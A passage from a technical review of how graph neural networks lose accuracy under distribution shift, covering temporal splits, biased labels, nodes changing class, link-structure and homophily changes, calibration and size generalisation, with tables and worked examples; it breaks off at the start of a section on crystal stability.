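| Fraudulent websites, GCN | 15.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Fraudulent websites, graph transformer | 19.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Banned workers, graph transformer | 60.3 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Banned workers, GraphSAGE | 58.4 | 32.2 | 17.1 |
| Explicit art, graph transformer | 49.3 | 42.7 | 40.1 |

A score below the third column means that the model became worse at ranking. GraphSAGE clearly did on banned workers, and there is also a small loss on explicit art. For the websites, rarer fraud could account for all of the GCN's fall from 15.6 to 4.9, but its 3.4 with the newer sites hidden is slightly too low for rarer fraud alone to explain. A score above the third column doesn't prove that the ranking held up, because the third column is a lower limit.

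Whatever its cause, the fall affects the staff who check flagged websites, because they have to look at more honest sites for each fraudulent one they find. A better model cannot make fraud common again, so a company should find out whether the fall comes from rarer fraud or a weaker model before it rebuilds the model. It should also ask why positives are rarer among later nodes. New workers and websites have had less time to be caught, so some of those labelled "honest" may be undiscovered offenders. Bazhenov and colleagues do not say whether this happened in their data.

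### Gradient-boosted trees and pretrained models

Many companies handle such tasks with gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Bazhenov and colleagues ran one version, LightGBM, first on each node's own features and then with the mean, maximum and minimum of each numerical feature over the node's neighbours added. These additions give the trees roughly the information that one round of message passing would collect. Each cell below lists the random score, the temporal score and the score with newer nodes hidden. The first column of scores has only two numbers per cell because hiding other nodes doesn't affect a model that doesn't use links.

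| Task | Trees, own features | Trees, with neighbours' features | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of a Pokec user | 5.1 / 4.1 | 12.2 / 5.5 / 4.6 | 50.1 / 25.1 / 17.2 |
| Category of an H&M product | 47.3 / 32.1 | 67.1 / 52.5 / 47.5 | 79.3 / 63.3 / 59.5 |
| Banned workers on Toloka | 49.9 / 15.9 | 62.2 / 31.8 / 45.5 | 60.3 / 34.2 / 22.9 |
| Price of an H&M product | 74.0 / 63.6 | 79.8 / 71.4 / 68.9 | 80.9 / 69.7 / 67.3 |
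| Views of a Twitch user | 13.4 / −9.6 | 62.1 / 43.6 / 24.8 | 75.6 / 65.8 / 60.7 |

Trees also lose accuracy over time, often as much as the GNN does. On product categories, the trees that used only each product's own features lost about a third of their accuracy on later products, while the graph transformer lost a fifth. In the hardest setting, one of the four GNNs had the best average score on every task except banned workers. In the Bitcoin result, by contrast, a random forest beat the GNNs. The comparison slightly favours the GNNs, since there were four of them, and the trees did not finish within 24 hours on the two website tasks.

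The random test was also a poor guide for choosing a GNN. On banned workers, the GCN and GraphSAGE scored almost the same on the random split (60.5 and 58.4), but the GCN scored much higher on the temporal split (46.7 against 17.1).

Graph foundation models are trained once on many graphs so that they need little or no further training on new ones. Bazhenov and colleagues tested four, and all did badly. In detecting fraudulent websites, AnyGraph scored 0.67 on the random split and 0.16 on the temporal one, almost the same as a constant prediction. OpenGraph found banned workers with an average precision of 44.6 on the random split but 9.1 on the temporal split, where a constant prediction scores 8.6. Three of the four do little or no fitting to the new graph, so hiding the newer nodes did not change their scores. This helped AnyGraph on Pokec, where it scored 9.2 in the hardest setting and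 beat the GCN (6.9) and GraphSAGE (8.0), though not the GNNs that weight their neighbours.

These results come from an early generation of such models. Bazhenov and colleagues note that two newer ones, G2T-FM and GraphPFN, achieve strong results on GraphLand. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (2026) compares nine foundation models, including both, with carefully tuned GNNs on ten of the datasets. G2T-FM reuses a model pretrained on ordinary data tables, which suits industrial graphs because their features are mostly numbers and categories rather than text.

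### Labels from one corner of the graph

*Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) describes how labelled nodes come to differ from the rest of the graph in spam and abuse detection. Abusers often make up less than 1% of accounts, so labelling accounts at random would find very few. Experts instead use rules of thumb or their own knowledge to choose which accounts to check, and those accounts tend to have a lot in common. Labels can also arrive late, so that they describe the graph as it was some time ago.

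To measure the effect on a GCN, Zhu and colleagues built biased training sets from academic graphs in which every label is known. They picked a random node, added nearby nodes of the same class, and repeated this until they had enough examples of each class. "Nearby" nodes are those that a random walk visits most often if it keeps jumping back to its starting point. The researchers made 100 such training sets for each of three graphs, and the GCN's score fell as the labelled nodes became less like the graph as a whole.

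Their method, SR-GNN, makes two corrections to ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the M labelled nodes:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta_i\, \ell(y_i, z_i) + \lambda\, d(Z_{\text{train}}, Z_{\text{IID}})$$

Here $\ell(y_i, z_i)$ is the error on node $i$, which has label $y_i$ and representation $z_i$. Setting every $\beta_i$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary training.

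The second term is a penalty. $Z_{\text{train}}$ is the set of representations of the labelled nodes and $Z_{\text{IID}}$ is the set for an equally large random sample of unlabelled nodes. The function $d$ measures how much the two sets differ:

$$d = \frac{1}{b-a}\lVert E(Z_{\text{train}}) - E(Z_{\text{IID}})\rVert + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\frac{1}{(b-a)^k}\lVert c_k(Z_{\text{train}}) - c_k(Z_{\text{IID}})\rVert$$

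Here $E$ is the mean, $c_k$ is the average k-th power of the deviations from the mean (so $c_2$ is the variance), and all values lie between $a$ and $b$. For example, if each representation is a single number between 0 and 1, the labelled nodes might have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the random sample 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The means differ by 0.3 and the variances by 0.1, so the first two terms add up to 0.4. To reduce the penalty, the network has to rely less on whatever sets the labelled nodes apart from the other nodes.

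The other correction is the weight $\beta_i$ on each labelled node. It is used for GNNs such as APPNP, which spread information along the links with a fixed formula, so a penalty cannot change how they do it. The weight makes nodes from overrepresented parts of the graph count for less. For example, if 80 of 100 labelled nodes come from a region that contains a fifth of the graph, weights of 0.25 for those 80 and 4 for the other 20 would restore the balance. SR-GNN finds the weights before training by matching the labelled nodes' positions in the graph to those of a random sample. It also sets a minimum weight, so that no node drops out, and keeps the total weight of each class the same.

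The main version of SR-GNN applies both corrections to APPNP. The table gives the percentage of nodes each model classified correctly. For the two larger graphs, ogb-arxiv and Reddit, 1% of the nodes had labels.

| Graph | GCN, random labels | GCN, biased labels | APPNP, biased labels | SR-GNN, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8 | 67.6 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Citeseer | 70.3 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
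| PubMed | 79.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 71.3 |
| ogb-arxiv | 66.0 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Reddit | 93.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 91.5 |

By these figures, SR-GNN recovers 34% to 58% of the accuracy that a GCN loses to biased labels. *Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Perozzi and Zhu, 2022), a summary for Google, where Ponomareva and Perozzi worked on the method, reports a 30–40% reduction in this loss. Part of the gain comes from using APPNP rather than a GCN. On Cora, that change added 3.7 points and the corrections added 2.2, while on PubMed the change added 2.8 points and the corrections added 7.9.

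SR-GNN's corrections assume that nodes with the same representation have the same distribution of labels in the labelled and unlabelled parts of the graph, so they address covariate shift but not concept shift. They also need the unlabelled nodes during training. Zhu and colleagues created the bias in the training sample themselves, and real experts may choose which accounts to label in ways that are harder to correct. A later section compares SR-GNN's successors with ordinary training.

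A company would not notice this problem if it took its test nodes from the same labelled pool, because the test would have the same bias. To detect it, the company would have to label a random sample of the whole graph. That takes a lot of labelling when abuse is rare. If one account in a hundred is abusive, checking 2,000 accounts would find about 20 abusers. But even a small sample would reveal many false alarms among ordinary accounts, which experts are least likely to have labelled.

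### Nodes that change class

The labels of people and companies in a network can change over time. *Simple yet Effective Node Property Prediction on Edge Streams under Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who moves from working with one department to working with another. A model trained on the earlier links may still place the employee in the old department.

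Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Label Shifters*, measured how often this happens. They built three datasets, each a series of snapshots of a network. In the first, researchers are linked if they wrote a paper together that year, and each researcher's label is the field they mostly published in, computer networks or machine learning. In the second, social media users are linked if they shared the same celebrity news story that week, and each user's label is whether more than half of the stories they shared were fabricated. In the third, listeners are linked if they played the same song that month, and each listener's label is their main genre out of five.

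In tests of seven dynamic GNNs, which combine information from successive snapshots, all did worse on nodes that had just changed class than on other nodes, by up to 50 percentage points. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of one of them, GCN-GRU, which adds a memory to a GCN. The last two columns show the same model with CHASE, the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Nodes changing class per snapshot | Unchanged nodes | Changed nodes | Unchanged, with CHASE | Changed, with CHASE |
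|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.6% | 97.0 | 63.9 | 96.3 | 82.3 |
| News sharers | 4.1% | 78.3 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 70.1 |
| Listeners | 18.8% | 79.5 | 50.1 | 93.7 | 80.1 |

When the models misclassified a node whose class had changed, they mostly predicted its old class. Among the listeners, the old genre accounted for up to 76% of these errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong genres.

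Kim and colleagues attribute this to message passing. Suppose a user's share of fabricated stories jumps from 0 to 1 while the user's four neighbours stay at 0. One round of averaging gives the user (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2, which is still close to the old class. Two of their measurements support this. Changed nodes that the models got wrong had fewer neighbours in their new class, and had had more neighbours in their old class before the change, than changed nodes that the models got right. The size of the change in a node's own features hardly differed between the two groups.

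They also found that the representations of misclassified nodes had stayed near the centre of the old class. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier works from those representations and would be expected to give the old answer whenever they had not moved. Another possible cause of the errors is that someone who switches between rock and metal may like both, which would make them hard for any model to classify. Kim and colleagues did not test a feature-only baseline, which would help to separate the two explanations. But borderline cases cannot explain all the errors, because CHASE classifies far more of the same nodes correctly with the same data.

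CHASE keeps the original GNN and adds three things. During training, it pulls the representation of each changed node towards the node's new class, and pulls harder when few of the node's neighbours belong to that class. It also trains a detector to estimate the probability that a node has just changed, from how much the features of the node and its neighbours have moved since the last snapshot and from its own earlier predictions. The final classifier receives this probability, the model's previous prediction and the node's own unaveraged features. For GCN-GRU on the listeners, the detector brought the largest single gain, raising accuracy on changed nodes from 62.2% to 76.5%.

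CHASE improved accuracy on changed nodes for all seven models on all three datasets. It also beat a version of each model that Kim and colleagues retrained before every test snapshot with the true labels of all earlier snapshots. Retraining didn't always help the original models, which makes sense if averaging over neighbours is the cause, since new weights don't change which nodes are neighbours.

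On changed nodes where CHASE's last prediction was wrong, its F1 was lower than the original models' by 4.6 points among the researchers and 8.0 among the news sharers. With only two classes, a wrong prediction becomes right when the label changes, so a model that detects the change and switches its answer makes a mistake. This is much less of a problem with five genres, where F1 rose by 22.5 points.

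Lee and colleagues argue that temporal GNNs, which update their representations with every new link, are so complex that they overfit the past. Their alternative, SPLASH, uses only plain neural-network layers and improved on the best competitor by up to 13.55%. To choose its input features, SPLASH fits a simple linear model to earlier labels and keeps the kind of feature that best predicts later ones, which is a small test on later data within training. However, one kind of feature it can choose describes a node's position in the network, and SPLASH fixes that position for every node in the training data. The employee who changed departments would keep the old position, and only the newer links could correct it.

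A temporal test would include nodes that change class, but its overall score could hide poor accuracy on them. If 2.6% of researchers change field, GCN-GRU is about 96.1% accurate over all researchers but misses more than a third of the changes. With CHASE, it catches far more of the changes, but overall accuracy falls to about 95.9% because it does slightly worse on unchanged researchers, who are far more numerous. A developer who compared only overall scores would choose the model that is worse at detecting change, so the test should report accuracy on changed nodes separately.

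## Changed links and larger graphs: theory and controlled experiments

In industrial data, features, labels and links change together, so tests on that data cannot isolate how much harm a change in links does. Researchers can isolate it with a small mathematical model or with synthetic graphs in which they change one property at a time. Both methods show how a GNN can become less accurate than a model that ignores links.

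### What happens when homophily falls

In a simple example, nodes belong to two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each node has one feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. Each node has 10 neighbours, and each neighbour independently shares the node's class with probability h, the homophily of the graph.

A model that uses only the node's own feature predicts the class from the feature's sign. For a node of class +1, the feature is positive with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a node of class −1, the feature is negative with the same probability, so the model is right 84% of the time for any value of h.

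Now consider a model that uses only the average feature of the 10 neighbours, and a node of class +1. A single neighbour has class +1 with probability h and class −1 with probability 1 − h, so its feature is on average

$$h \cdot 1 + (1-h)\cdot(-1) = 2h - 1$$

The average of 10 neighbours has the same centre. Two things make a neighbour's feature vary. Its class is uncertain, which contributes a variance of 1 − (2h − 1)² = 4h(1 − h), and the feature varies within the class, which contributes 1. Averaging over 10 independent neighbours divides the total by 10:

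$$\text{variance} = \frac{4h(1-h) + 1}{10}$$

At h = 0.8 the average is usually positive for class +1, so a model trained there learns to answer +1 when the average is positive. If the average is roughly normal, this rule is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2h-1}{\sqrt{(4h(1-h)+1)/10}}\right)$$

At h = 0.8 the centre is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √0.164 = 0.405. Their ratio is 1.48, and Φ(1.48) = 0.93. The table applies the same rule, without retraining, to graphs with other values of h.

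| Homophily of the deployment graph | Centre for class +1 | Variance | Correct using neighbours | Correct using own feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.136 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.8 (training) | 0.6 | 0.164 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.184 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.196 | 67% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.184 | 18% | 84% |

The normal approximation loses little accuracy. Summing the exact probabilities over every possible number of same-class neighbours gives 92.8% at h = 0.8 and 17.6% at h = 0.3.

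At h = 0.3 the neighbours still contain useful information, because a model with the opposite rule would be right 82% of the time. The trained model fails because a neighbour average that indicated one class in training now indicates the other. Increasing the number of neighbours from 10 to 40 raises accuracy to 99.8% at h = 0.8 but lowers it to 3% at h = 0.3. Neighbours may have misled GNNs in the same way on the Bitcoin graph.

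A skip connection reduces the failure but does not prevent it. The linear rule that works best at h = 0.8 gives the neighbour average 3.7 times the weight of the node's own feature. This rule is right 96% of the time at h = 0.8, 70% at h = 0.5 and 40% at h = 0.3.

The change can also be hard to notice. Neighbour averages have the same distribution over the whole graph at h = 0.2 as at h = 0.8, because the two classes have swapped places. A company that monitored only those averages would miss the drop in accuracy from 93% to 7%. To detect it, the company would have to compare each node with its neighbours. The product of a node's feature and its neighbours' average has a mean of 2h − 1, which would fall from 0.6 to −0.6, and measuring this requires no labels.

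### Which classes link to which

Links can change in ways that homophily, a single number, does not capture. *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines conditional structure shift as a change in P(A | Y), where A is the pattern of links and Y the classes of the nodes. Under this shift, the classes link to each other at different rates than before, as in the earlier example of particle collisions.

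Suppose a payment network has 200 honest and 200 fraudulent accounts, with these average numbers of links:

| Account | Training graph | Deployment graph |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 honest, 20 fraudulent | 30 honest, 20 fraudulent |
| Fraudulent | 20 honest, 10 fraudulent | 20 honest, 20 fraudulent |

An account with 20 neighbours of each kind is probably honest in the training graph and probably fraudulent in the deployment graph. Many correction methods, including SR-GNN from the previous section, train a GNN to produce similar representations in both graphs. That cannot help here, because the correct label for the same neighbourhood differs between the two graphs. For an example of this type, in which the nodes to classify have no features of their own, Liu, Li and colleagues proved that a one-layer GNN forced to match the two sets of representations has an error rate of at least 25%.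 Without that restriction, a GNN's error rate can get arbitrarily close to zero as the graph grows.

Their method, StruRW, changes the training graph instead. It estimates how often nodes of class i link to nodes of class j:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of links between classes } i \text{ and } j}{\text{nodes in class } i \times \text{nodes in class } j}$$

During training, it multiplies each message from a class-j neighbour to a class-i node by the deployment value of B divided by the training value. In the example, honest accounts link to each other at a rate of 0.10 in training and 0.15 in deployment, so messages between them get a weight of 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. Messages between fraudulent accounts get a weight of 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and all other messages keep a weight of 1. An honest training account now receives the equivalent of 30 honest and 20 fraudulent messages, and a fraudulent one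 receives the equivalent of 20 of each, as in the deployment graph.

The deployment labels are unknown, so StruRW uses the model's own predictions instead and updates the weights as training proceeds. To limit the damage from wrong predictions, it sets each weight to (1 − λ) + λ × ratio, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

Pairwise Alignment, a later method by Liu and colleagues, corrects three weaknesses of StruRW. One is that StruRW's weights change the total size of the messages as well as the mix. Pairwise Alignment compares only the mix of classes among a node's neighbours. In the example, honest accounts go from 50% honest neighbours to 60%, so the weights are 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for honest neighbours and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for fraudulent ones. Over the original 40 messages, these weights still sum to 40, so the result is still an average.

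StruRW also treats the model's predictions as correct, while Pairwise Alignment accounts for their errors. Suppose a model flags 80% of fraudulent and 10% of honest accounts in the training graph, and 24% of all accounts in the deployment graph. If its error rates have not changed, the share of fraudulent accounts f satisfies 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.24, so f is 20% rather than 24%. Pairwise Alignment solves similar equations for the pairs of classes at the two ends of a link. It also corrects for label shift, which StruRW ignores, by using the estimated class shares to give more weight in training to classes that are more common in deployment.

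The table shows results from the Pairwise Alignment experiments, all with GraphSAGE. Ordinary training does not correct for distribution shift. In the citation tasks, the model predicts where a paper appeared or its subject. The collision tasks are the particle problem described earlier. Collision scores are F1 and the others are accuracy, all out of 100.

| What changed between training and deployment | Ordinary training | StruRW | Pairwise Alignment |
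|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the papers (average of ten pairs) | 22.1 | 27.1 | 35.6 |
| Period of the papers (up to 2011, then 2016–2018) | 52.6 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Other collisions nearby, from 30 to 140 | 18.8 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| Other collisions nearby, from 50 to 10 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Physical process, with similar links | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Synthetic graph, mix of neighbours | 57.0 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
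| Synthetic graph, number of neighbours only | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 |

The corrections help most when the mix of neighbours changes a lot, and very little when something else changes. The original StruRW experiments followed the same pattern. On synthetic graphs with three classes, the best version of StruRW raised accuracy from 36.5% to 88.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best existing method. Homophily there was about 0.38 in the training graph and 0.83 in the deployment graph, so a GNN can fail even when the links have become more informative. On seven pairs of real citation graphs, adding StruRW to ordinary training raised accuracy by 7.7 points on one pair and changed it by less than 2 points on each of the others.

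These methods rest on strong assumptions. Pairwise Alignment assumes that features within each class do not change between the two graphs and that links form independently of each other given the classes. Its equations hold only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in both graphs, which is only true once the correction has worked. The method therefore alternates between training the model and re-estimating the weights, and keeps the early weights close to 1.

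Both methods need the deployment graph during training and require retraining for each new graph. Zhang and colleagues call this training-time adaptation. In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose the best version of each model using labels from 20% of the deployment nodes. StruRW also used those labels to estimate its weights. A company with no deployment labels would probably see smaller gains. Even after correction, the model in the country test misclassified almost two thirds of the papers.

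### Confidence when homophily changes

A change in links also affects calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analysed this with the same two-class model, in which a GNN averages over neighbours and multiplies the result by a scale set in training. This gives a score t, which is positive for class +1. The GNN's confidence is σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so a score of 2.2 means 90% confidence.

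If the scores for the two classes are normal with centres m and −m and variance s², Bayes' rule gives the true chance that a prediction with a positive score t is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mt/s^2}} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

Confidence and accuracy agree only if the slope κ is 1. Suppose the model is calibrated on a training graph with homophily h_s and then used on one with homophily h_t. By Bahi's theorem, the new slope is the ratio of one quantity, q, in the two graphs:

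$$\kappa = \frac{q(h_t)}{q(h_s)}, \qquad q(h) = \frac{2h-1}{1 + 4\rho h(1-h)}$$

Here ρ measures how well the features separate the classes. It is the squared distance of each class centre from zero, divided by the variance within a class, so ρ = 1 in the example above. For a model calibrated at h = 0.8, the theorem gives:

| Homophily of the deployment graph | Slope κ | Predictions with 90% confidence that are right |
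|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.59 | 21% |

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number T. The best T is 1/κ, or about 3.6 when homophily has fallen to 0.6. But developers normally choose T using labelled nodes held out from the training graph. Those nodes have the old homophily, so κ and the best T are both 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Using more labelled nodes from that graph or a separate T for each node would not help, because the labels contain no information about the new homophily. When homophily falls below 0.5, no positive T works, because the model is then wrong more often when it is more confident.

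Bahi describes the slope as independent of the number of neighbours, but this holds only if nodes have the same number in both graphs. The training scale is proportional to the number of neighbours, so if each node has twice as many neighbours in deployment, κ doubles. With unchanged homophily, predictions made with 90% confidence would then be right 99% of the time. Doubling is realistic, as in the earlier estimate for Pokec.

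In simulations, the predicted T differed from the best one by 0.11 on average. Bahi then tested five real graphs by adding noise to their features, and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A single T chosen with deployment labels reduced the error to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. A T chosen on the training graph reduced the error on four of the graphs but raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth. These feature-noise tests are a weaker test of the homophily argument because the links did not change. When Bahi rewired 75% of the links in one graph, the error on that graph rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and a single T again corrected it.

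Bahi also proposed a method, STAC, that estimates the deployment accuracy without labels and chooses T to match it. On the real graphs, STAC was worse than no correction in all five cases. On one of them, it estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38.

### Why a GNN can fail on larger graphs

A GNN can run on a graph of any size, so it can be trained on small graphs, where labels are easier to get, and then used on large ones. A simple task shows how this can fail. Suppose a GNN has to count the links in a graph. Every node starts with the value 1 and adds up its neighbours' values, and the model gives it the score a + b × (number of neighbours). The readout sums these scores. Each link is counted once from each end, so a graph with n nodes and L links gets a total of a × n + 2b × L. The right weights are a = 0 and b = 0.5, which make the total equal L.

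If every training graph has 10 nodes and 15 links, any weights with 10a + 30b = 15 fit perfectly. For example, a = 1.5 and b = 0 use only the number of nodes, and on a graph with 20 nodes and 60 links they give 30 instead of 60. Training starts from random weights and moves to a nearby solution, so it has essentially no chance of reaching the correct weights exactly. Even the solution with the smallest squared weights gives 57. Adding one training graph with 10 nodes and 20 links would determine the weights, because only a = 0 and b = 0.5 fit both graphs.

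*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more general version of this result. A node's d-pattern is the information about it that is available to a GNN after d rounds. In a graph without features, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours that each of those neighbours has. Two nodes with the same d-pattern get the same output from any GNN with d rounds. Conversely, for any finite list of d-patterns, a GNN with d + 2 layers can produce any chosen output for each pattern.

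Because of this independence, a GNN can fit the patterns in small graphs and still give any output for patterns that occur only in large ones. Yehudai and colleagues show that for any task a GNN can solve, if every large graph contains at least one pattern absent from the small graphs, some slightly deeper GNN is perfect on the small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on the large ones.

The theorem proves only that such bad solutions exist. To find out whether ordinary training leads to them, Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the output of a GNN whose weights they had set at random. They then trained a second, wider GNN to reproduce those labels, so a perfect solution for every size was certain to exist. Any two nodes were linked with probability p. They trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with p = 0.3, where a node has about 15 neighbours on average at the upper end, and ran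 these tests:

- When they kept p at 0.3 and increased the graphs to 150 nodes, the error grew steadily. Nodes in those graphs have about 45 neighbours, and hardly any have as few as in the training graphs.
- When they lowered p as the graphs grew, so that the average number of neighbours stayed the same, the model did far better.
- When they fixed the size at 100 nodes and varied p from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was lowest at p = 0.15, which again gives about 15 neighbours.

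The number of neighbours therefore mattered more than the number of nodes. Error on held-out small graphs was practically zero throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure. Deeper GNNs did worse, which fits the theory, because a 3-pattern contains more detail than a 1-pattern and so is less likely to recur.

Yehudai and colleagues also tested seven real collections of graphs, three from social networks and four from molecular biology, each with two classes. They trained on the smallest half of the graphs and tested on the largest tenth. The distance column shows how much the patterns in small and large graphs differ, from 0 if they are equally common in both to 1 if none occur in both. The last column is for a model that first learned to describe the patterns around nodes in both small and large graphs, a step that needs no labels.

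| Collection | Distance between patterns | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs | Large graphs, with pattern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 |

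Accuracy fell on five of the seven collections, by 7 to 15 points. The distance between patterns predicted the size of the fall poorly. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points on the two NCI collections, where the distance was only 0.16, but didn't fall on Proteins, where it was 0.48. Some other difference between small and large graphs must matter too, such as how common each class is. Pattern training raised the average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%, still short of the 70.0% on small ones. It didn't solve the link-counting task.

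*d*-patterns also leave out cycles. In a ring without node features, every node has two neighbours, so a ring of 6 nodes and a ring of 60 have the same patterns. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) argues that cycles therefore need separate treatment. In its biological datasets, graphs of different sizes became more alike in overall structure after the researchers matched their cycle lengths.

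### When transfer to larger graphs works

*On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes size transferability, which is whether one fixed model behaves similarly on graphs of different sizes, from size generalisation, which is whether a model trained on small graphs gives correct answers on large ones.

The *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains transferability through graphons, which are rules for link probabilities that can generate graphs of any size. If two graphs come from the same rule and the GNN averages over neighbours, its outputs on them should be close, because averages over 15 and 45 neighbours estimate the same quantity. This explains why changing only the number of neighbours did so little harm in the Pairwise Alignment experiments. Yehudai and colleagues' graphs with p = 0.3 also share one rule, but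 their GNN adds up messages, and a sum triples when the number of neighbours triples. However, a model that only averages cannot count, and its outputs on two graphs can be similar but wrong.

The strongest guarantees of correct answers are for tasks with a known algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied the task of finding the distance from a starting node to every other node. For each node, the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance from the start to the length of the link joining them, and takes the smallest sum as the node's new distance. If one neighbour is at distance 3 and joined by a link of length 2, and another is at distance 4 and joined by a link of length 0.5, the sums are 5 and 4.5, so the new distance is 4.5. This is a round of message passing that takes a minimum,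 and a minimum does not grow with the number of neighbours.

Nerem and colleagues analysed a tiny GNN with five weights, trained on eight graphs that were each a path of one or two links. If its error on every training node is below 0.005, its result for one step of Bellman–Ford on a graph of any size differs from the correct value by at most 10% of that value plus 0.1. For full-sized GNNs, they added a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. Bellman–Ford is the exact solution with the smallest penalty, so a model that gets close enough to the lowest possible loss must carry out the algorithm. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, K, which reach only nodes within K links of the start, so larger graphs with longer routes need more steps.

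Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended this approach to other problems, including the cheapest set of links that connects all nodes. Their proof needs three conditions:

- Every possible input, of any size, must be close to some training graph, using a distance that reflects how a GNN processes graphs.
- The correct answer must change only gradually with that distance.
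- A penalty during training must make the model's output change just as gradually.

Suppose the model's output and the correct output each change by at most 2 per unit of distance between graphs, every graph is within 0.01 of a training graph, and the error on each training graph is at most 0.01. The error on any graph is then at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

The first condition fails in the situation Yehudai and colleagues describe, where larger graphs keep producing patterns unlike any in training. The second is unlikely to hold for fraud, where a single payment can change the correct answer. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard GNNs cannot learn a wide range of other algorithms. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a guarantee for choosing which sites to open to serve a set of customers, but the guarantee is limited because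 the GNN and its training set depend on the size of the graph.

Experiments without such guarantees give mixed results. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained models on synthetic graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Models became only about 2% less accurate at finding each node's community, a task that depends mostly on nearby nodes. Counting the triangles in a whole graph was harder. Three models learned to do it on small graphs, but only two of them still worked on larger ones: GPS, which combines message passing with attention across the graph, and NSD. The third, GIN, uses only message passing and failed.

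*Going with the Flow* (2025) tested GNNs that estimate how much influence each participant has in a network flow problem. Models transferred better from small graphs to large ones than from large to small, although models trained on 20 nodes did worse on 100-node graphs than models trained on 50. Transfer between sizes worked best when every node was linked to every other. A node then has 19 neighbours in a 20-node graph and 99 in a 100-node graph, so the two sizes share no neighbourhood patterns. New patterns can therefore cause failure but do not always. The same models transferred poorly between graphs of different density, and a later section covers shifts in density.

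A developer who plans to use a model on graphs larger than any labelled ones can first hold out the largest labelled graphs and check how the error changes with the gap in size. Accuracy fell further when Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest 30% of graphs and tested on the largest 5% than when the two groups were closer in size. If the error already rises within the labelled range, it will probably rise further beyond it. Comparing the number of neighbours per node in the training and deployment graphs takes even less work and requires no labels.

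## Predicting the stability of crystals added to a database after training

Chemists looking for better batteries or solar cells can list far more crystals than they can make. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall et al., 2023) reports that experimenters have tested about 100,000 materials and researchers have simulated about 10 million, but basic chemical rules allow at least 10 billion combinations of four elements. A GNN trained on simulated crystals can screen candidates quickly, so slower methods are needed only for the most promising ones.

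Each crystal is a separate graph, so adding one to a database does not change the model's input for the others, unlike adding a payment to a bank's network. The shift occurs because researchers add different kinds of crystals over time. A model trained on an old version of the database may have had nothing like the new ones in its training data.

### Formation energy and stability

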